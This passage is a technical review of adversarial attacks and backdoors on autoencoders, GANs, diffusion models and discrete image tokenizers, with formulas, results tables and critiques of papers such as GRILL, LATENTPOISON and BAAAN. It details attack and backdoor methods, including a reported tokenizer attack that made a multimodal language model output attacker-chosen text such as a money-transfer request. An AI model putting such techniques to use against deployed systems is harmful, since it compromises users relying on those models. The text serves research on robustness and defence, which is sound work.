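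They attacked 25 random pairs of original and target images from MNIST and SVHN, using 100 values of C from 2⁻²⁰ to 2²⁰ for each pair. For each value, they measured how much the input had changed and how far the reconstruction was from the target. The reconstruction's similarity to the target increased almost linearly with distortion until the altered image's code matched the target's, after which further distortion had no benefit. At the levels of distortion that usually mislead classifiers, the reconstructions hardly changed. By choosing C by hand, they could still find altered images that resembled the original but whose reconstructions approached the target.

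VAEs resisted this kind of attack slightly better than deterministic autoencoders. Lu and Chen found deterministic autoencoders more robust, but to changes made directly to codes rather than to inputs, so the two results do not contradict each other.

Tabacof and colleagues then ran the same procedure on classifiers. The probability of the target class jumped suddenly at a certain level of distortion, which seemed to distinguish classifiers from autoencoders. But the straight line reappeared when they plotted the logits, the raw scores that a classifier's last step turns into probabilities. Part of the apparent robustness of autoencoders may therefore come from how it is measured, since a small shift in scores can flip a label and an image has no comparable threshold. The first-order approximation also predicts the straight lines.

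Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, reduced each of these curves to one number, the area under the distortion–distortion curve. The horizontal axis gives the size of the perturbation as a fraction of the distance between the original and target images. The vertical axis gives the distance from the reconstruction to the target, scaled to be 1 for the unaltered input and 0 when the result is as close to the target as the model's reconstruction of the target itself. They ran each attack with 51 values of C, joined the points and took the area underneath. An area near 1 means the attack achieved little. Unlike the classifier loop of Kos and colleagues, which checks only the output's class, this measure needs no labels and reflects whether the output looks like the chosen target.

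If the curve falls in a straight line to zero at distortion h and stays there, the area under it is h/2. An attacker with no knowledge of the model could fade the original image into the target. If the autoencoder reconstructs every blend faithfully, the line reaches zero at h = 1 and the area is 0.5. An area well below 0.5 therefore means that the perturbation exploited the model, while an area well above it means that the search did worse than a fade.

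### Latent and output attacks on DRAW

This scale affects how to interpret the best-known comparison by Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues. They attacked a VAE with fully connected layers, a convolutional VAE and DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds an image over several steps. They tested DRAW with one step and with 16, and with and without attention, which restricts each step to a small window of the image. Each area in the table is an average over MNIST, SVHN and CelebA, with 20 image pairs from each and two code sizes.

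| Model | Latent attack | Output attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 0.95 | 0.47 |

They conclude that recurrence and attention both make DRAW more resistant. The results for latent attacks support this, since the areas rise sharply from one step to 16. Under output attacks, recurrence without attention does not help. The area is 0.27 with one step and 0.26 with 16, about the same as for the plain VAE. Attention does help, raising the area from 0.27 to 0.37 with one step and from 0.26 to 0.47 with 16.

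An attacker can choose the more effective method for each model, so the lower figure in each row is the fairer estimate of resistance. By that measure, the full DRAW is still the hardest model to attack, but its lead over the plain VAE shrinks from almost fourfold to less than twofold. The reported overall score of 0.71 for the full DRAW averages the results of a strong attack and a weak one.

The areas of 0.75 and 0.95 are also far above 0.5. One of the 51 values of C was zero, which removes the penalty on distortion, so a search that ended at the target image would have brought the area down to about 0.5. These figures are therefore evidence that the latent search failed on the 16-step models, but little can be inferred from them about whether a good perturbation exists. The search may have failed because the gradient weakens as it passes back through all 16 steps. DRAW may also correct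 errors as it builds the image, because each step receives the error that remains on the canvas. Tabacof and colleagues had suggested this as a reason to expect robustness. The experiment did not separate the two explanations.

None of these attacks reproduced its target well without distortions that a viewer would notice at once. The paper calls CelebA the hardest dataset to attack, but in its own figures, averaged over all models and both attacks, MNIST has the highest area (0.47, against 0.40 for CelebA and 0.31 for SVHN).

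### GRILL: when a weak gradient makes a model look robust

A failed search on a vulnerable model produces the same measurements as a sound search on a robust one. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* links one kind of failed search to near-zero singular values inside the network. It is the retitled 2026 version of the GRILL (Gradient Signal Restoration in Ill-Conditioned Layers) paper by Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025).

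An attacker computes the gradient by working backwards from the output, multiplying by the transposed Jacobian of each layer. If a layer has a singular value of 0.001, the gradient shrinks a thousandfold in the corresponding direction, and two such layers in a row can shrink it a millionfold. This small gradient is accurate for very small perturbations, which have almost no effect along that direction. But the budget allows larger perturbations, and because the layers are nonlinear, a larger change may reach a region where the same layers transmit it strongly. A search that starts where the gradient is near zero gets little information about where such changes lie, so it can settle on a mediocre perturbation.

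Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues begin with a simpler case, in which only the decoder contains such layers. Let d_lat be the distance between the codes of the original and altered images, and d_out the distance between their reconstructions. The attack maximises the product of the two. By the product rule its gradient is

$$\nabla(d_{lat}\,d_{out})=d_{lat}\,\nabla d_{out}+d_{out}\,\nabla d_{lat}$$

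If the decoder flattens ∇d_out, the second term remains, because ∇d_lat passes through the encoder only.

In a real autoencoder the encoder may contain near-zero singular values too. GRILL therefore treats every layer as a possible boundary between encoder and decoder. For a network of n layers, let d_k be the distance between the original and altered images' activations after layer k. The attack maximises

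$$d_{out}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}d_k$$

within a fixed budget per pixel value. The gradient is

$$\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}d_k\Big)\nabla d_{out}+d_{out}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\nabla d_k$$

The gradients of the distances measured after the early layers pass through only a few layers on the way back to the input, so at least some of them are likely not to vanish. Distances in different parts of a network can differ greatly in size, but multiplying them also keeps the larger one from dominating, because a 10 per cent increase in either factor raises the product by 10 per cent.

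The product lets the output influence the attack's direction only while ∇d_out is nonzero, even if it is weak. If ∇d_out is exactly zero, d_out only scales the remaining gradient and leaves its direction unchanged. The attack's optimiser, Adam, rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradient, so it mostly cancels this scaling. The intermediate layers alone then determine the attack's direction.

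### GRILL on five undefended autoencoders

For the standard tests, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues optimised one universal perturbation, added to every image, for each attack and model. They measured the L2 distance between clean and attacked reconstructions on 2,000 images. Each attack had up to three variants, whose objectives used L2 distance, cosine similarity or Wasserstein distance. The comparison is between the best variant of GRILL and the best variant of the ordinary latent or output attacks.

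Of the five models, the β-VAE and the TC-VAE, which penalises statistical dependence between code numbers, are fairly small and trained on faces. NVAE is a deep VAE with many levels of codes, and DiffAE decodes with a diffusion model. MAE, a masked autoencoder, learns to fill in hidden parts of an image and has no KL term. NVAE is the most extreme case, with near-zero singular values in the weight matrices of many layers. The last layer of DiffAE's encoder is also a severe case, and the other three models have only mild ones.

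| Model | Budgets per pixel value | Distortion at the middle budget, best ordinary attack | Distortion at the middle budget, GRILL | Change at the three budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | 0.035, 0.04, 0.05 | 37.6 | 59.0 | +44.9%, +56.7%, +38.1% |
| DiffAE | 0.22, 0.26, 0.30 | 83.9 | 97.5 | +16.3%, +16.2%, +13.9% |
| TC-VAE | 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 | 10.5 | 11.1 | +1.8%, +5.3%, +12.7% |
| β-VAE | 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 | 11.9 | 11.2 | +3.8%, −5.5%, −0.5% |
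| MAE | 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 | 224.8 | 223.9 | −0.3%, −0.4%, −1.3% |

Distortions can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the calculation covers whole batches of images for some models and averages over single images for others.

The largest gains came on the two models with the worst layers, as the explanation predicts. On the β-VAE and MAE, GRILL made little difference or did slightly worse. The TC-VAE fits the explanation less well, because its gain reached 12.7 per cent without any very small singular values. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues take this as a sign that GRILL has benefits beyond repairing gradients. In their table, the L2 variant of GRILL has the same distortions on the TC-VAE and the β-VAE, to two decimals at all three budgets, which may be a copying error. Such an error would not change the comparison much, because the cosine variant also beat the ordinary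 attacks on the TC-VAE, by almost as much at the two larger budgets.

Five models are too few to establish that near-zero singular values cause the vanishing gradients. NVAE and DiffAE are also deeper than the β-VAE and TC-VAE, and differ from them in architecture and training. The singular values describe weight matrices, whereas the gradient depends on the Jacobians of layers that include nonlinear steps. The 2026 version of the paper describes the vanishing gradients as "associated with" near-zero singular values, which is as much as this evidence can support.

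A bigger weakness is that, on NVAE and DiffAE, the paper compares GRILL only with latent attacks. It leaves out the output attack because decoding takes a lot of computation in both models. Yet on the β-VAE and the TC-VAE, the output attack was the stronger of the two ordinary attacks. On the β-VAE at a budget of 0.07, it caused a distortion of 14.7, against 10.3 for the latent attack, or about 42 per cent more. An output attack with a similar advantage on NVAE would cancel most or all of GRILL's gain. It is unclear whether it would have one, since NVAE's decoder may flatten the gradient, as the theory suggests, and the published figures do not test this.

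According to the paper, both GRILL and the latent attack used only the encoder in these two models. The full method, which includes the distortion of the decoded image as a factor, therefore does not appear to have been used where the reported gains are largest. With this restriction, GRILL required no more computation than the latent attack, at about 173 billion arithmetic operations per step on NVAE and 140 billion on DiffAE, because the distances after intermediate layers come from values that the encoder computes anyway.

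The largest perturbation budget for NVAE, 0.05, is about one and a half times the usual 8/255. The budgets for DiffAE range from 0.22 to 0.30, roughly seven to ten times the usual limit. If DiffAE's pixel values run from −1 to 1, those multiples are halved, because the full range is twice as wide. Changes this large can be easy to see. The published algorithm optimises the universal pattern on the test set, so it is unclear how well the pattern would work on new photographs.

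The paper shows examples of perturbations fitted to single images, from NVAE and DiffAE at budgets of 0.03 and 0.08. GRILL visibly deformed faces that the latent attack left almost intact. These are selected images with no average reported, and they come from small budgets, where GRILL helps most. The paper notes that the ordinary attacks caused comparable damage at larger budgets.

Removing the final distortion, d_out, from GRILL's objective and maximising only the sum of the intermediate distances weakened the attack on both NVAE and DiffAE, and made it much weaker on NVAE. Including d_out evidently helps, but the experiment does not show that multiplying by it is better than adding it, because the sum tested leaves it out. A weighted sum that includes d_out would be the proper comparison. In another experiment, the damage to NVAE grew as the share of its layers included in the objective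 rose from 30 to 100 per cent.

They also plotted the gradients during the attacks. For the ordinary attacks on NVAE and DiffAE, the values cluster tightly around zero, while for GRILL they spread out much more widely. This confirms that GRILL receives larger gradients, but it is weaker evidence that small gradients caused the ordinary attacks to fail, because Adam compensates for a uniformly small gradient and a different objective would have gradients of a different size anyway. A more direct test would start the ordinary attack from the perturbation GRILL found and check whether that perturbation scores higher on the ordinary attack's own objective than the one the ordinary attack found.

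GRILL requires the model's weights and gradients all the way back to the input. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues also used it against models with a run-time defence. They report preliminary results on two models that answer questions about images, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. On 300 images, Gemma 3's answers drifted further from their original meaning under GRILL than under five other attacks. For Qwen 2.5, they give only examples. The method does not carry over directly to discrete tokenizers, because their rounding step interrupts the gradient.

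## Changing the latent code directly and planting triggers in training

An attacker who alters an input can change the latent code only through the encoder. In the sender-and-receiver setting of Kos and colleagues, a different attacker could intercept the code between the encoder and decoder and change it directly. The decoded picture must still pass for an ordinary output, and the altered code should not stand out among genuine ones.

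### Tampering between encoder and decoder

One fixed change can work on almost any code, as Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017), in *LATENTPOISON*, found. They trained a VAE with 200-number codes on CelebA faces of 64 by 64 pixels, each labelled as smiling or not smiling. They then learned a single vector Δz. Adding it to a code moves the decoded face from one class to the other, and subtracting it does the reverse. For a face with label y (1 for smiling, 0 for not smiling), the attacker minimises

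$$J(\Delta z)=\ell\big(C(D(z\pm\Delta z)),\,1-y\big)+\|\Delta z\|_p$$

where z is the code, D the decoder and C a classifier that looks at decoded faces. The cross-entropy ℓ is large when the classifier does not give the opposite label. The second term keeps the change small. With p = 1 it concentrates the change in a few of the 200 numbers, and with p = 2 it spreads the change thinly over many.

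Creswell and colleagues attribute the success of a single vector to the nearly linear structure of the latent space, where smiling and non-smiling faces differ by roughly the same displacement throughout. The attacker computes Δz once and then adds it to each intercepted code. The researchers say the attack needs the codes and a classifier's output but not the VAE's weights. However, J contains the decoder's output, so minimising it by gradient descent requires derivatives through the decoder. Write access to the codes is therefore enough only once the attacker has Δz.

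A receiver might grow suspicious if a classifier's confidence were different for forged faces. The paper's abstract describes the confidence as approximately equal before and after an attack, which overstates the similarity. With an ordinary VAE and p = 2, mean confidence was 0.79 for genuine smiles and 0.98 for forged ones. The table gives the confidence in forged faces minus the confidence in genuine reconstructions of the same class.

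| When the attacker learns Δz | Forged smile, p = 1 | Forged smile, p = 2 | Removed smile, p = 1 | Removed smile, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the VAE's training | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| During training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| During training that also uses the labels | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

In ten of the 12 cases the classifier was *more* certain about the forgeries, so a monitor that flags unusual certainty might catch them. The paper doesn't test such a monitor, and the figures are averages over only 100 test images. Controlling the VAE's training gave the attacker no consistent advantage. The paper also calls adding a smile the stealthier direction, although its figures show a larger gap for that direction in five of the six comparisons.

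A defender can also check the codes themselves. If they follow the standard normal prior, 99.5 per cent of their values lie between −2.807 and 2.807. Creswell and colleagues calculate that shifting a number by 1 raises its chance of falling outside that range from 0.5 to 4 per cent, while a shift of 5 raises it to 98 per cent. By this criterion, small changes to many numbers are less likely to expose the attacker than large changes to a few. But the criterion applies to only one number in one code at a time. An attacker who always adds a smile shifts every altered code in the same way, and a defender can look for that shift in the average. Over 100 codes, the mean of a standard normal number has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a constant shift of 0.3 would move the mean by three standard deviations.

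Lu and Chen instead optimised a separate change for each code and capped its size at ε. Their untargeted attack maximises the difference between the reconstructions from the altered and original codes. Their targeted attack minimises the distance between the altered code's reconstruction and a picture the attacker chooses, in their case an entirely black image. Both run ten steps of projected gradient descent. The codes had 10 numbers for MNIST digits, 30 for clothing images and 128 for CelebA faces. At ε = 1, the targeted attack turned digits into almost entirely black pictures.

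It is unclear how small these changes are. The paper defines ε as a Euclidean distance, but its update moves every number by the same step and then clips, which usually enforces a separate limit on each number. Under a per-number limit of 1, a ten-number code can move by √10, or about 3.2. That is the typical length of a code drawn from the standard normal prior, so the change could be as large as the code itself. The step size was also 1, which is coarse for limits between 0 and 1, and smaller steps might cause more damage at the same ε.

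Besides the ordinary VAE, Lu and Chen attacked two variants that match codes to the prior without the KL term. One uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two sets of samples, and the other uses the Shapiro–Wilk test of normality (SWT). They scored each model by an area derived from its distortion curve, where a larger area means the attack damaged reconstructions less. With structural similarity as the metric and the black target, the areas on MNIST were 0.514 for the SWT model, 0.378 for the ordinary VAE and 0.305 for the MMD model. On faces, all three were between 0.433 and 0.438.

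Their finding that deterministic autoencoders withstand code changes better than VAEs is based on smaller differences. The MMD model scored 0.203 in its deterministic form and 0.183 as a VAE on MNIST, and 0.2252 and 0.2243 on faces. The SWT-VAE scored 0.183 on MNIST in this comparison but 0.514 in an earlier table, although the paper describes the attack settings as the same. This unexplained gap is so large that it is hard to rely on an advantage of 0.02.

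Lu and Chen also varied the weight of the dependence penalty in a TC-VAE. Raising it from 1 to 50 lowered the area on MNIST from 0.084 to 0.074, so the heavily penalised model was slightly easier to attack through its codes. Such penalties tend to protect models against altered inputs, but they may make direct changes to the code more effective by crowding the codes together, as a heavy KL term does.

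The researchers tried to harden a VAE by adding a second step to its training. After each ordinary update, they searched for the change to the latent code, of up to 0.05, that most damaged the reconstruction. They then adjusted only the decoder to return the original image from the altered code. Under attack, this model did better than the ordinary one on LPIPS, a perceptual measure of the difference between images. On structural similarity, it did better only when the attack was about as strong as those used in training, and worse when the attack was much stronger. The paper shows the gains as curves, without exact numbers.

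For latent codes sent over a network, a message authentication code is a stricter check than any of these. The sender uses a secret key to attach a short tag, and a receiver with the key can detect practically any alteration, regardless of its effect on the decoder's output. This does not help if the attacker controls the sender's machine or a pipeline step that legitimately edits codes.

### Searching latent space for images that fool a separate classifier

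An attacker can also use an autoencoder against an ordinary classifier that doesn't contain one. The attacker searches the autoencoder's latent space for a code that decodes to an image the classifier will mislabel. The attacker doesn't need to intercept anyone else's code, because they run the autoencoder privately and submit only the decoded image.

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *LATENT TRANSFER ATTACK*, used the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for this. They had the weights of a surrogate classifier f and relied on transferability to fool others. The attack has four parts:

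1. Encode the clean image x once. Its code z₀ is the starting point.
2. Decode the current code z, and pass the picture to the surrogate in four randomly resized and cropped versions, since the target's own preprocessing is unknown.
3. Adjust z to make the surrogate's errors larger, with a penalty on pixel changes above a budget of 16/255. Repeat this and the decoding 150 times.
4. After every tenth adjustment, blur the difference z − z₀ slightly across the latent grid, to remove small artefacts.

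The quantity to minimise is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\ell\big(f(t(D(z))),y\big)\big]+\lambda\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\;|D(z)_i-x_i|-\epsilon\big)$$

where t is a random resizing and cropping, y the correct label, n the number of colour values and λ = 10 the weight of the penalty.

The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table leaves out the surrogate model, which the paper includes in its averages. The attack always succeeds on the surrogate when it is the convolutional network ResNet-50. P2FA and BFA are earlier attacks that optimise pixels, and DiffAttack uses a diffusion model. The last column comes from a test in which eight people judged whether single images were original or modified.

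| Attack from ResNet-50 | Success on four other convolutional networks | Success on four transformer-type networks | Peak signal-to-noise ratio | Judged original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 94.5% | 68.1% | 26.9 dB | 11.5% |
| BFA | 91.6% | 72.8% | 26.9 dB | not tested |
| DiffAttack | 50.0% | 41.9% | 23.3 dB | 57.0% |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 90.9% | 86.5% | 22.3 dB | 19.0% |

The latent attack outperformed the pixel attacks only on transformer-type networks, which process an image as a set of patches. On convolutional networks, both pixel attacks did slightly better.

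The attacks were not compared at equal distortion. If no colour value changed by more than 16/255, the peak signal-to-noise ratio would be at least 20 log₁₀(255/16), or 24.05 dB. The latent attack averaged 22.3 dB, and only 18.8 dB with VGG-16 as the surrogate, which gave its highest average success rate (98.4 per cent). The budget hardly restrains the attack, whose success rate stayed between 89.5 and 89.9 per cent for every budget from 4/255 to 32/255. The penalty in the formula seems too weak to enforce the budget. If every colour value exceeded the budget by 16/255, the penalty would be only about 0.63, while the classifier's loss can rise by several units.

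Larger changes therefore partly explain why the attack transfers. They can't be the whole reason, since DiffAttack altered images by a similar amount and transferred far worse, though it also aims for a natural look. Shaar and colleagues point to the kind of change, since their perturbations are mostly broad, smooth variations, which resizing and denoising remove less easily than fine noise. When the target first purified its inputs with a diffusion model, the latent attack still succeeded on 63.9 per cent of images, against 35.5 per cent for the best rival.

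In separate trials, optimising the code without random transformations, penalty or blurring already gave a success rate of 96.8 per cent, but image quality was visibly poor at 19.9 dB. Adding only blurring raised quality to 23.0 dB but cut success to 82.0 per cent, and then adding the random transformations brought success back to 90.3 per cent. Much of the visible damage comes from reconstruction error. Encoding and decoding images with no attack lowered their quality to 26.0 dB and made classifiers err on 10.2 per cent of them.

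Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoid that damage by adding only a decoded difference to the original image:

$$x'=x+D(z)-D(z_0)$$

When z = z₀, the two decodings cancel and the original image is unchanged. As z moves away from z₀, the image keeps texture that the autoencoder cannot rebuild, because that texture is already in x. Without this step, the example images came out blurred and discoloured.

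Their attacker needs no surrogate for the main search and sees only the label that the target classifier returns for each query. The search moves away from z₀ until the label changes, then finds a point z_b on the boundary by repeated halving. Around z_b it tries small random shifts u_k and averages them with a sign:

$$\hat n=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\phi_k\,u_k$$

where φ_k is +1 if the shifted picture achieves the attacker's goal and −1 if it does not. This average estimates the direction that leads most directly across the boundary. The search then follows a semicircle whose diameter runs from z₀ to z_b. A point on it at angle ψ from the diameter lies at a distance of ‖z_b − z₀‖ cos ψ from z₀, so each new boundary point is at least as close to the original code as the last.

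On ImageNet, Khine and colleagues forced ResNet-50 to give a particular wrong label to 200 images. After 10,000 queries, the perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 12.8, and structural similarity was 0.960. Khine and colleagues claim a sixfold reduction in perturbation size, but this is relative to CGBA, a pixel version of the same semicircular search, whose perturbations averaged 77.9. Another pixel attack, HSJA, averaged 21.6, so the improvement over the best rival was about 1.7-fold. When any wrong label counted as success, CGBA needed smaller changes than the latent attack on a vision transformer, 1.7 against 3.1.

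The method's benefit comes from keeping the original image. The paper also claims that the method doubles the dimension of the search, from the k numbers of a code to 2k, but the search still has at most k dimensions. The paper's proof gives 2k as an upper bound for differences between any two decoded images, while in the attack one of the two is always D(z₀). Subtracting a fixed image shifts the set of decoded images without adding dimensions.

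In the targeted version, if the starting code doesn't produce the desired label, the attacker adjusts it for up to 50 steps by gradient descent on a classifier's loss. An attacker who sees only labels would need a substitute model to do this. Khine and colleagues' latent attack sends the target thousands of similar pictures, which a service might notice, whereas the latent transfer attack can send one.

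### Backdoors in autoencoders and GANs

An attacker who controls training can build the manipulation into the model as a backdoor. The model then works normally until its input contains a trigger known to the attacker. *BAAAN* (Salem, Sautter and colleagues, 2020) describes its attacks as the first backdoors for autoencoders and generative adversarial networks. The attacks require control of the training procedure, which is more access than poisoning methods such as Nightshade need.

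The autoencoder's trigger was a coloured square in a corner of the image, measuring 20 by 20 pixels on 128-by-128 face images. On most batches, training penalised the difference between the image and its reconstruction as usual. On the rest, the attacker added the square to the images and penalised the difference between the output and a target, which was either one fixed picture or the negative of the input.

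When the target was fixed, the triggered output matched it almost perfectly. Inverting the input is harder because the output depends on the image, but the mean squared error on triggered faces was still only 0.0036. On clean faces the error was 0.0031, about 0.0004 higher than that of a clean autoencoder. A user who saw only reconstructions of ordinary images would be unlikely to notice the backdoor.

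A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator turns a vector of random noise, which serves as the latent code, into an image. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Salem and colleagues put the trigger in the noise vector by setting its last value to −100. They trained the generator against two equally weighted discriminators. One compared images from ordinary noise with the original dataset, and the other compared images from triggered noise with a dataset chosen by the attacker.

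They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower score means a closer match. In one test, a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, produced handwritten digits instead when the noise carried the trigger. Its ordinary images scored 8.7, 1.6 per cent worse than a clean GAN's. Its digits scored 4.6, about 3.4 per cent worse than those of a GAN trained for digits.

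This trigger would be easy to block because standard normal noise practically never contains a value near −100. A range check would stop it, and so would having the user draw the noise. Salem and colleagues say that other triggers can work, but they did not test any defence on either kind of model.

Learned image compression is an obvious target for an autoencoder backdoor because the encoder and decoder run on separate machines. *BadBlocks* (2025) cites a 2023 attack of this kind by Yi Yu and colleagues, which puts the trigger in an image's frequency components rather than in a visible patch.

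### Backdoors in diffusion models and their detection

Diffusion models also start from noise, and attackers can use it in the same way. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes attacks in which adding a pattern, such as a small white box, to the starting noise makes the model generate a predefined image. During training, the attacker mixes the pattern into the noising process for a small part of the dataset, so the model learns to remove the noise and pattern together, leaving the target image. Normal training on the rest preserves ordinary outputs. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark of these attacks, lists BadDiffusion among the first and VillanDiffusion as its extension to models that take prompts.

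In a latent diffusion model, the starting noise is a latent code, so an attacker needs access to that noise to use this kind of trigger. An attacker who can only type a prompt needs a trigger in the text. According to *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), one such attack, EvilEdit, needs neither training nor data. It changes a few weights in the cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the image, so anyone who redistributes a model could make the change without having trained the model.

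The defences look for side effects of the trigger. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) says that methods developed for other kinds of model do not transfer directly to diffusion models, partly because these build their output over many steps. It describes T2IShield, which detects triggers in prompts by checking whether the cross-attention maps of different words look alike. *Backdoor Sentinel* instead checks the consistency of the noise over time.

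Two other detectors, Elijah and TERD, try to reconstruct the trigger. *Parasite* (2025) argues that they succeed largely because earlier attacks used visual triggers and fixed targets, and proposes a backdoor hidden by steganography (concealing data inside an image) to evade them. The target of BAAAN's image-inverting autoencoder already changed with every input, so a detector that searches for one recurring output would have had none to find.

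A backdoor may also affect prompts that contain no trigger. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) reports that poisoning a diffusion model's text encoder damages the images for concepts close to the attacker's target. It links the damage to the encoder's geometry, reporting that poisoning makes the encoder more sensitive to small changes, as measured by its Jacobian, and distorts its latent space mainly along a few directions. Tests that count only how often the trigger works would miss this damage, so the paper measures how far the representations of neighbouring concepts drift and how well their images still match the prompts.

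## Attacks on discrete image tokens

Tokens are the indices that a discrete tokenizer passes to its decoder. All vectors with the same nearest codebook entry form a cell and receive the same token, so a perturbation that leaves every vector in its cell does not change the decoder's output.

Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) built on this property in *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*. They described tokens as "invariant under small perturbations" and added them to the input of image classifiers. Most of their classifiers did better on unusual images, such as sketches and corrupted photographs, but nobody had optimised those images to push the encoder's vectors out of their cells.

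### Two codebook entries on a line

Suppose the encoder outputs a single number h and the codebook has two entries, 0 and 1. The boundary between their cells is at 0.5.

| Clean h | Shift | Shifted h | Entry before and after | Change that the decoder receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0, then 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0, then 1 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0, then 1 | 1 |

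Rounding erases the shift in the first row but makes the same shift ten times larger in the second. How well rounding protects against an attack depends on how far h is from the boundary and how much the encoder amplifies input changes. If it amplifies them tenfold, an input change just above 0.02 can push h from 0.30 across the boundary.

The rounded output has a derivative of zero inside each cell and no derivative at the boundary. A robustness score based on the Jacobian would therefore be perfect, and a gradient search through the rounding step would have no direction to follow, even if the tokenizer were vulnerable to attack.

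Wider cells give some protection. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) found that rounding an agent's observations to a small codebook reduces an attacker's options, while robustness with a larger codebook approaches that of a model without rounding. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) reports that accuracy in classifying radio signals stayed above 95 per cent under small to medium perturbations with a discrete autoencoder, but fell to 54 per cent with a VAE under projected gradient descent at a budget of 0.1. Image tokenizers have less room for wide cells because they need to preserve detail. TiTok, for example, has 8,192 codebook entries and uses 128 tokens per image, and an attacker can push all 128 vectors at once.

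Image tokens can change even without an attacker. In *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025) decoded generated tokens into images and encoded those images again. Only 66 per cent of the tokens stayed the same, compared with 99.5 per cent of a language model's text tokens. The figure for image tokens fell to 31 per cent after strong JPEG compression and 17 per cent after added noise. One reason they give is that image tokenizers are trained to reconstruct images, not tokens.

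### Attacking the vectors before rounding

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, avoid the missing derivative by attacking the encoder's output before rounding:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\|E(x+\delta)-E(x)\|^2$$

Here E(x) is all of the image's vectors before rounding, joined into one list, and ε is the budget. The same kind of latent attack works on continuous codes. The attacker needs the encoder's weights, but no labels, no codebook and no access to the model that processes the tokens. Bhagwatkar and colleagues didn't attack the indices themselves because an index carries almost no information about its entry's meaning, so entries 17 and 18 need not be similar.

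The table compares the label-free attack with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks that uses the correct labels and the whole classifier, on two models that classify images by matching them to text. FuseLIP reads TiTok's tokens, while UniTok is a tokenizer whose features line up with those of a text encoder. AutoAttack was run with a straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient past the rounding step, as van den Oord and colleagues did in training. Imagenette consists of ten easy ImageNet classes.

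| Accuracy | No attack | Label-free, 2/255 | Label-free, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseLIP on Imagenette | 93.6% | 70.5% | 37.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| UniTok on Imagenette | 99.2% | 7.1% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UniTok on ImageNet | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Rounding gives these models no useful protection, even against perturbations of 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. Label-free attacks often come close to supervised ones, according to the paper. This holds for UniTok but not for FuseLIP, where the label-free attack fails on most images at 2/255.

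An attack can change nearly all of an image's tokens without changing the model's answer. On ImageNet photographs at 4/255, the label-free attacks that failed against FuseLIP still altered an average of 126 of the 128 tokens.

An attacker can also target a particular image by minimising the distance between the input image's vectors and the target's. In the paper's examples, an attacker with access only to the tokenizer used this method to make a multimodal language model built on UniTok describe the target image instead of the one it received. With access to the language model as well, Bhagwatkar and colleagues made it output sentences they chose, including a request to transfer money. They report no success rate for either attack.

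In attacks with 2,500 search steps and perturbation limits of 4/255 and 8/255, TiTok's decoded images were the most distorted, while the subjects of FlexTok's images remained clearly recognisable. Yet the attacks were about equally effective against classifiers built on these tokenizers. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suspect a structural difference between the tokenizers but did not identify it.

The UniTok examples also show that a supervised attack towards a target class can change the label while the altered image still decodes to something close to the original. A label-free attack towards a target image, however, pulled the reconstruction towards that image.

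### Fine-tuning the encoder and its price

The defence that Bhagwatkar and colleagues propose trains the encoder on the label-free attack. They adapted it from a method for continuous image encoders. It minimises, on average over the training images,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\|E_{new}(x+\delta)-E_{old}(x)\|^2$$

where E_new is the encoder in training and E_old the original. The new encoder learns to give an attacked image the vectors that the original encoder gave the clean one. The codebook, the decoder and any language model stay as they were, so the new encoder can replace the old one directly. Rounding helps here, because the new vectors only have to land in the right cells.

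One pass through ImageNet gave the following accuracies for UniTok on ImageNet, with AutoAttack as the attack.

| Budget during fine-tuning | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 66.9% | 31.9% | 10.5% |
| 8/255 | 58.3% | 40.3% | 23.6% |
| 12/255 | 50.4% | 36.5% | 25.6% |
| 16/255 | 42.3% | 32.1% | 23.6% |

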